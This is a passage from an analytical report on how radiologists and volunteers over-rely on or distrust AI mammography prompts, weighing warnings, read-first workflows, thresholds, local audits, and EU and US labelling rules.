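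All these physicians were responding to written advice, which often included an argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to over-rely on AI, though it notes that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly. A box on a mammogram comes with no argument, so a reader might find it easier to dismiss, but when the software marks nothing, the reader has nothing to dismiss.

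### Do results from untrained readers carry over?

The Warwick results may apply to radiologists because volunteers and radiologists make similar mistakes. Both have to search an image piece by piece, and the readers tested by Taib and colleagues missed far more of the cancers that the AI had missed, despite many years of experience. This supports using volunteers to study how over-reliance happens, but the same warning won't necessarily work on both groups. Volunteers may accept a box because they can't judge the tissue inside it, whereas radiologists can judge the tissue but may trust the software because it has nearly always been right.

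Radiologists' expertise could make a warning more useful, because evaluating a prompt they suspect is wrong takes skill. It could also make the warning less necessary. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who also trusted the AI less. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice. But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less experience of mammography.

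For clinicians who are already sceptical, a strong warning might do harm. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which people more often went wrong by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. The radiologists at the University of Chicago who dismissed 70% of CAD's correct prompts made the same mistake, and an instruction to ignore the prompts would have made it worse. The scoping review found that people with negative attitudes to AI agreed with it less often, but none of the studies it covered tested whether such attitudes improved performance.

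Distrust doesn't reliably lead people to reject advice either. Participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The study contrasts this with work by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall. The dermatologists, like radiologists reading mammograms, were specialists judging images in their own field.

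In the Warwick study, the strong warning did not detectably help with cancers that had no prompt, and this is probably the finding most likely to carry over to radiologists. The warning did not mention these cancers, and radiologists also struggle with them. The benefit on healthy images with a wrong prompt is less likely to carry over, since screening readers already handle such prompts fairly well.

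Radiologists also spend much longer on each case. The volunteers in Kunar and Watson's second experiment spent less than two seconds on an image. AuntMinnie reports median reading times of 25 to 34 seconds for the readers in the eye-tracking study, depending on the number of prompts. The radiologists in the film experiment averaged 79 seconds per mammogram and were more accurate on the ones they spent longer than average reading.

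However, taking more time doesn't necessarily make clinicians rely less on the AI. Those radiologists took 89 seconds on average when they opened a wrong suggestion and still chose the right category, but 113 seconds when they opened a suggestion that was too high and gave a rating that was also too high. The images may have been harder in the second case, but the radiologists could also have spent the extra time looking for something to justify the AI's high rating.

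In the clinic, a radiologist can often compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which provide evidence that doesn't depend on the software's prompt. Tissue that has looked the same for years is less worrying, and a new mass may stand out even if the software hasn't marked it. A radiologist with earlier images may need a warning less, but can also do more in response to one. The Warwick volunteers had no earlier images, and the radiologists in the film experiment judged two views of each breast on their own computers.

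Accountability could have a similar effect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts who feel strongly responsible for their decisions may reject algorithmic advice. In their own experiment, the radiologists stood to gain only a chance at a free conference ticket, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Real responsibility might make readers search more carefully after a warning. It might also make them accept every alarming prompt, because they would rather recall a healthy woman than miss a cancer.

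Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that experiments in which clinicians only accept or reject AI advice leave out too much of clinical work. Wrong advice may still lead a clinician to order a test that reveals the correct diagnosis. This objection applies to some extent to wrong prompts in breast screening, because a woman recalled unnecessarily has further tests that usually clear her. It applies much less to missing prompts, because a woman whose cancer is overlooked by both the software and the reader goes home without further tests.

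Most of the radiologists tested so far were, like the volunteers, new to the software. In the film experiment, 71% had never used CAD or AI, and Hall reports that the readers tested by Taib and colleagues had little experience of AI. Long use may change people in ways that neither group can show. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a study in which endoscopists became worse at finding abnormalities unaided after routine work with AI. If the same happens to radiologists, a warning may persuade them to rely on their own search after that search has become less reliable.

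## What follows for the design, labelling and use of diagnostic aids?

The more cancers a diagnostic aid finds, the weaker the case for telling readers to distrust it. A warning that makes readers doubt every prompt can cause them to miss more cancers than it helps them find. Makers and hospitals will probably do better to give readers information about particular errors and to use procedures that limit over-reliance without lowering trust in every prompt. However, there is little evidence for these alternatives, and the rules in Europe and the United States rely partly on messages that have had little effect in experiments.

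### When a warning prevents more misses than it causes

Let s be the share of cancers that the software marks correctly. Suppose a warning lowers the miss rate by a on all the other cancers, which have a wrong prompt or none. Suppose it also raises the miss rate by b on the correctly marked ones, because some readers now dismiss good prompts. The warning reduces misses overall only if

(1 − s)a > s·b

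The table shows what this means if a is 10 percentage points.

| Cancers marked correctly (s) | b must stay below | Change in misses per 100 cancers if b is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.7 points | 2.2 fewer |
| 80% | 2.5 points | 0.4 more |
| 90% | 1.1 points | 1.7 more |

The values of a and b are invented, because no experiment has measured either precisely. At Warwick, where s was 60%, the strong warning may have reduced misses on wrongly prompted cancers but had no detectable effect on unprompted ones. If it reduced misses on wrongly prompted cancers by 10 points and didn't change misses on unprompted ones, a would average only 5 points, and b would have to stay below 3.3.

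Current software can flag well over 60% of cancers. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a program assessed 15,356 examinations alongside two human readers. It flagged 102 of the 115 cancers that they found between them, or 89%. At that level, if a is still 10 points, b would have to stay below 1.3. The program's true share is probably lower, because the 115 exclude cancers that both the readers and the program missed.

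The same calculation applies to false alarms. If the software marks a quarter of healthy images and a warning lowers the false-alarm rate on those images by 10 percentage points, the overall rate falls only if the rate on unmarked healthy images rises by less than 3.3 points.

A warning can also increase missed cancers while reducing unnecessary recalls. Suppose 10,000 women are screened, 60 of whom have cancer, and the software correctly marks 90% of the cancers and wrongly marks a quarter of the healthy women. With a at 10 points and b at 3, the warning causes about one more missed cancer. If it also lowers false alarms by four points among the healthy women the software marks, about 99 fewer women go through an unnecessary recall. A screening service might accept this trade-off, but it should be aware of it.

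A warning is more likely to work if it directs readers to the unmarked tissue without changing how much they trust the marks, which would raise a without raising b. Even such a warning could lead to many recalls for each cancer found. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German screening in which software tagged some examinations as normal. Among 260,739 examinations read with the software, radiologists recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag, and 20 of them had cancer, or about one cancer for every 95 recalls.

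A warning that only made radiologists more willing to recall women whose mammograms had no prompts would probably lead to a similar or higher number of false recalls per cancer found. A warning that made them better at seeing unmarked cancers (a higher d′, not just a lower criterion) would lead to far fewer, but no experiment has yet found a message that does this.

### What distrust costs

Radiologists can trust software too little even when it carries no warning. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial at Capio St Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI system assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women. When a radiologist or the AI flagged an examination, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that one radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists.

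Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) examined those discussions in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*. The first two columns of figures come from *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* (Radiology Business), and the last column is derived from them.

| Who flagged the examination | Women recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged examinations |
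|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist alone | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

The radiologists were about a third as likely to recall a woman when only the AI had flagged her examination as when only a colleague had. Yet the AI's flags led to the detection of about twice as many cancers. The radiologists seem to have required stronger evidence to act on the AI's flags than on a colleague's, and may therefore have failed to recall some women with cancer.

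The figures can't show how many. *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases* (Iversen, 2025) presents the result as a lower chance of recall for women with cancer, but the percentages are of flagged examinations, most of which were presumably from healthy women. The AI's flags may also have been a mixture of obvious mistakes and fairly obvious cancers. Radiologists who sorted these correctly would recall few women and find cancer in many of them. Only follow-up of the women who weren't recalled could distinguish this from excess distrust of the AI.

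Still, the third-reader study gives a reasonable idea of the trade-off in dismissing everything flagged only by the software. A hospital that did so would have missed 10 of the 115 cancers, although finding them took 861 more discussions and 149 more recalls, which is a real burden.

### Why "ignore the prompts" cannot be a standing instruction

A hospital buys a detection aid so that its readers will use it. If they obey an instruction to ignore the prompts, the hospital has paid for nothing, and the readers miss any cancers the software would have helped them find. If they disobey, as the Warwick volunteers evidently did, they learn that they don't have to follow safety instructions.

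The instruction would also undermine the basis on which US regulators accept these products. The rule for mammography aids, which AGORA's *Medical image analyzer* reproduces, requires a maker to show that the device improves readers' performance when they use it as instructed, and a device that readers ignored could not improve their performance.

Radiologists need permission to overrule a prompt, and a temporary or limited order to disregard the software sometimes makes sense, for example after a faulty update or for a group of patients in whom it doesn't work. A blanket instruction to disregard it every day is different. It might also let a maker blame the radiologist for every error, whether or not the radiologist followed the software.

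### Naming the errors to expect

A warning about a known type of failure lowers trust only where the software is weak, so it avoids much of the problem in the break-even calculation. The best evidence for such warnings comes from Cabrera and colleagues, though none of their tasks involved mammography.

Makers could base such warnings on studies of the software's mistakes. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a comparison in which AI and radiologists wrongly flagged the same share of examinations, 10%, but the AI marked nearly three times as many individual spots, often benign calcifications. Dense breasts accounted for 24% of the AI's false positives and 57% of the radiologists'. A general warning would lower trust in the software even in dense breasts, where it may have been less prone to false alarms than radiologists. A warning that many wrong prompts fall on benign calcifications would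 be more useful.

Other candidates need testing for each product. For instance, *Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector* examined the software from ScreenTrustCAD on women whose biopsies had found no cancer.

Specific warnings are harder to write for missing prompts than for wrong ones. Makers would have to collect cancers that the software missed and look for a pattern, without which no specific warning is possible. Even if they find one, readers who know about it may feel safer than they should about everything the warning leaves out. Specific warnings still seem the most promising kind, though nobody appears to have tested them on radiologists reading mammograms.

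### Reading first, then checking

An unaided first reading has better experimental support than any warning, though the evidence comes mostly from volunteers and the advantage shrinks as the software improves. The German study used a more selective version, in which an alert could prompt radiologists to look again at an examination they had judged unsuspicious but the software had rated highly suspicious.

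Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancers, fewer than three recalls per cancer. Because alerts appear only after a disagreement, they occur in just 0.9% of examinations, which is rare enough for readers to take each one seriously. A second radiologist might have found some of the 204 cancers anyway, so they can't all be counted as extra detections. The software also had some influence on the first reading, through its normal tags.

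Reading the image before seeing the software's output doesn't help if the reader then abandons a correct finding. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* includes a case in which a physician had found a cancer, saw that the software had not marked it, and withdrew the finding. The FDA's rule for mammography forbids radiologists to drop a suspicious finding because CAD left it unmarked. Software could support this rule by saving the first answer and asking for a reason before the reader withdraws a finding. This design is sensible, but it would add work, and readers who know that withdrawing a finding is troublesome might record fewer findings.

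### Practice on failures

Training radiologists on examples of the software's errors could plausibly protect them from being misled by them, but no trial has shown that it does. The main argument for such training is that radiologists would otherwise seldom see the errors that matter.

Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening examinations a year, 30 of which contain a cancer, and the software leaves 10% of cancers unmarked. The radiologist then encounters about three unmarked cancers a year and may not learn about the ones they overlook until much later, if ever. A training set with 30 such cases would present as many unmarked cancers in an afternoon as the radiologist would otherwise encounter in ten years, and would give immediate feedback on each.

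A set like that could also give a false impression of how often cancer occurs or how often the software fails. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists without AI flagged 59% of 758 examinations, half of which had a cancer. Different radiologists had flagged 34% of the same examinations when they originally read them in ordinary screening. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, since the readers differed, but trainees could easily leave a session full of failures too ready to recall women. Trainers should give the true error rates along with the examples.

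### Moving the threshold

Most detection software calculates a score and shows a prompt when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong prompts but increases the number of missing ones. The threshold also affects what counts as an error. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) shows a mammogram that a commercial system rated "intermediate risk", which could count as positive or negative depending on the threshold. The woman was not diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

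Missing prompts seem to do professionals more harm than wrong ones, which is an argument for a low threshold. People may also search more thoroughly when prompts are often wrong, as they did in the experiment by Moher and colleagues. But frequent false prompts may lead readers to dismiss correct ones, as the University of Chicago radiologists did. None of the experiments on over-reliance changed the threshold of a real system and measured what readers did on each kind of image, so the best threshold is unknown.

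Thresholds can instead determine which examinations people read at all. RSNA describes a strategy in which the AI makes the decision when its confidence is high, and two radiologists read the rest. In an evaluation, this strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, similar to the rates for reading by two radiologists. Radiologists cannot over-rely on the AI in the cases it decides, because they do not read them. But if the AI classifies a cancer as normal with high confidence, no warning could prompt a radiologist to catch it, so the strategy's safety depends on whether that confidence is justified.

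### Local audits

A hospital needs to know s for its own patients before it can judge how strong a warning should be, and the maker's figure may not apply to them. In ScreenTrustCAD, for example, Swedish radiologists examined Swedish women's mammograms with software originally trained on mammograms from South Korea, the United States and Britain. An update can also change a device's performance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a US maker can agree with the FDA on a plan for future changes and then make them without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

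An audit should record what the software marked, what the reader decided before and after seeing the marks, and whether the woman had cancer. Overall results can hide how readers respond to the software. The main ScreenTrustCAD result was favourable, and the radiologists' apparent distrust appeared only when Dembrower and colleagues separated the examinations by who had flagged them.

Counting only misses would be misleading too. In the reader-bias study, AI support lowered the radiologists' sensitivity from 84% to 78% but raised their specificity from 67% to 85%. By the signal detection formulas, d′ rose from 1.42 to 1.80, meaning they became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and c rose from −0.28 to 0.13, meaning they became more reluctant to report cancer. A hospital that saw only the extra misses might warn against the software, but adjusting how readily its radiologists recall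 women would be a more direct remedy.

The main weakness of local audits is that they include too few cases. A service that screens 20,000 women a year might have 120 cancers, 12 of them unmarked. If its readers were as badly affected as those tested by Taib and colleagues, they would find about five of the 12 instead of eight or nine, but a few difficult cancers could produce the same difference by chance. Hospitals would have to pool their cases to measure over-reliance on missing prompts.

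### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on organisations that make or use high-risk AI systems, which can include AI-enabled medical devices. Article 13 requires makers to supply instructions for use that state the system's expected accuracy, known circumstances that may affect it, and foreseeable risks, including those from misuse (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Where applicable, the instructions must also help the hospital interpret the output. Article 15 requires makers to declare accuracy metrics, but neither article specifies which ones. A maker might therefore meet the duty to declare accuracy with a sensitivity figure alone, which did not help the Warwick volunteers.

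The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to provide the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and to disregard that output in any particular situation. It doesn't prescribe a warning, so a maker could use training or interface design instead. The clause on automation bias doesn't require evidence that awareness reduces errors, but the article's first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so a regulator could reasonably ask for more than a sentence in a manual.

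Under Article 26, hospitals must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is too short for an audit of missed cancers, because many come to light more than six months after screening.

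These requirements will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, the date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on staff knowledge. The original law required makers and hospitals to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

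The EU could also reduce the requirements before they take effect. The amended Act requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will limit them because other product laws already give equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the Commission has separately proposed making medical device law the primary framework. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee voted 28 to 3 in favour of removing duplicated requirements, with a vote of the full Parliament due later that month. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, so the duty to guard against over-reliance may survive in another law.

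### What US rules require

An order by the FDA (2020) sets the binding US rule for software that marks possible breast cancers on mammograms. The labelling must describe the intended reading procedure and user training, discuss situations in which the device may fail, and summarise its test results, including results for relevant subgroups. Separate rules cover software that also estimates the probability of disease or sorts patients by urgency, as some current AI products do.

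The FDA's most detailed advice on warnings is in a non-binding 2022 guidance document on detection aids for lung and colon CT scans and chest X-rays. It doesn't cover mammography, but the problem is the same there. The FDA suggests telling users that they "should not rely solely on the output" and should fully review all of the patient's images. It also gives a sample warning that names a specific condition in which the device is ineffective.

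The FDA guidance recommends more extensive training than most of the studies provided. It recommends that users see typical examples of correct and incorrect marks, and of areas the device was right or wrong to leave unmarked. They should also learn the device's known limitations, such as failing to identify calcified nodules. If users can choose among thresholds, training should help them pick one, and the manual should give the sensitivity and false-positive rate at each setting.

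The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general in January 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA calls for clear labelling that explains how the AI works and what its limits are. An FDA agenda includes a final version on its "B-list" of planned documents.

### The rules beside the experiments

The rules and recommendations overlap only partly with the messages that researchers have tested.

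| What makers should provide | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help in staying aware of automation bias (EU) | Film on the pitfalls of AI, shown to radiologists by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | No significant effect on errors, but small groups |
| Accuracy figures (EU and US) | Sensitivity figure given to volunteers by Kunar and colleagues | No detectable effect on misses; more false alarms with the two weaker systems |
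| A warning not to rely solely on the output, with an instruction to review everything (FDA guidance) | Mild warning given to volunteers by Kunar and Watson, without that instruction | No detectable effect |
| Known situations in which the system fails (EU and US) | Descriptions of weak spots tested by Cabrera and colleagues, outside mammography | Users caught more errors |
| Practice with typical correct and wrong outputs (FDA guidance) | No randomised comparison in radiologists | Unknown |

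The FDA's suggested warning deserves its own test. It is mild about the software and doesn't describe the marks as often wrong, so it gives readers little reason to dismiss correct ones. Unlike the order at Warwick, it firmly instructs readers to examine everything and not to ignore anything, which makes it one of the few existing messages aimed at cancers the software hasn't marked. However, radiologists already know that they should review the whole image, so a reminder may add nothing.

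Article 13 requires information for the organisation that uses the system, so a manual can meet this requirement even if no radiologist reads it. Hospitals should give radiologists the information that affects their readings: how many cancers in 100 the software leaves unmarked, how many of its prompts are wrong at the hospital's own cancer prevalence, which errors are typical, and what changed in the last update. They should also use these figures to correct any exaggerated claims in the manufacturer's sales material.
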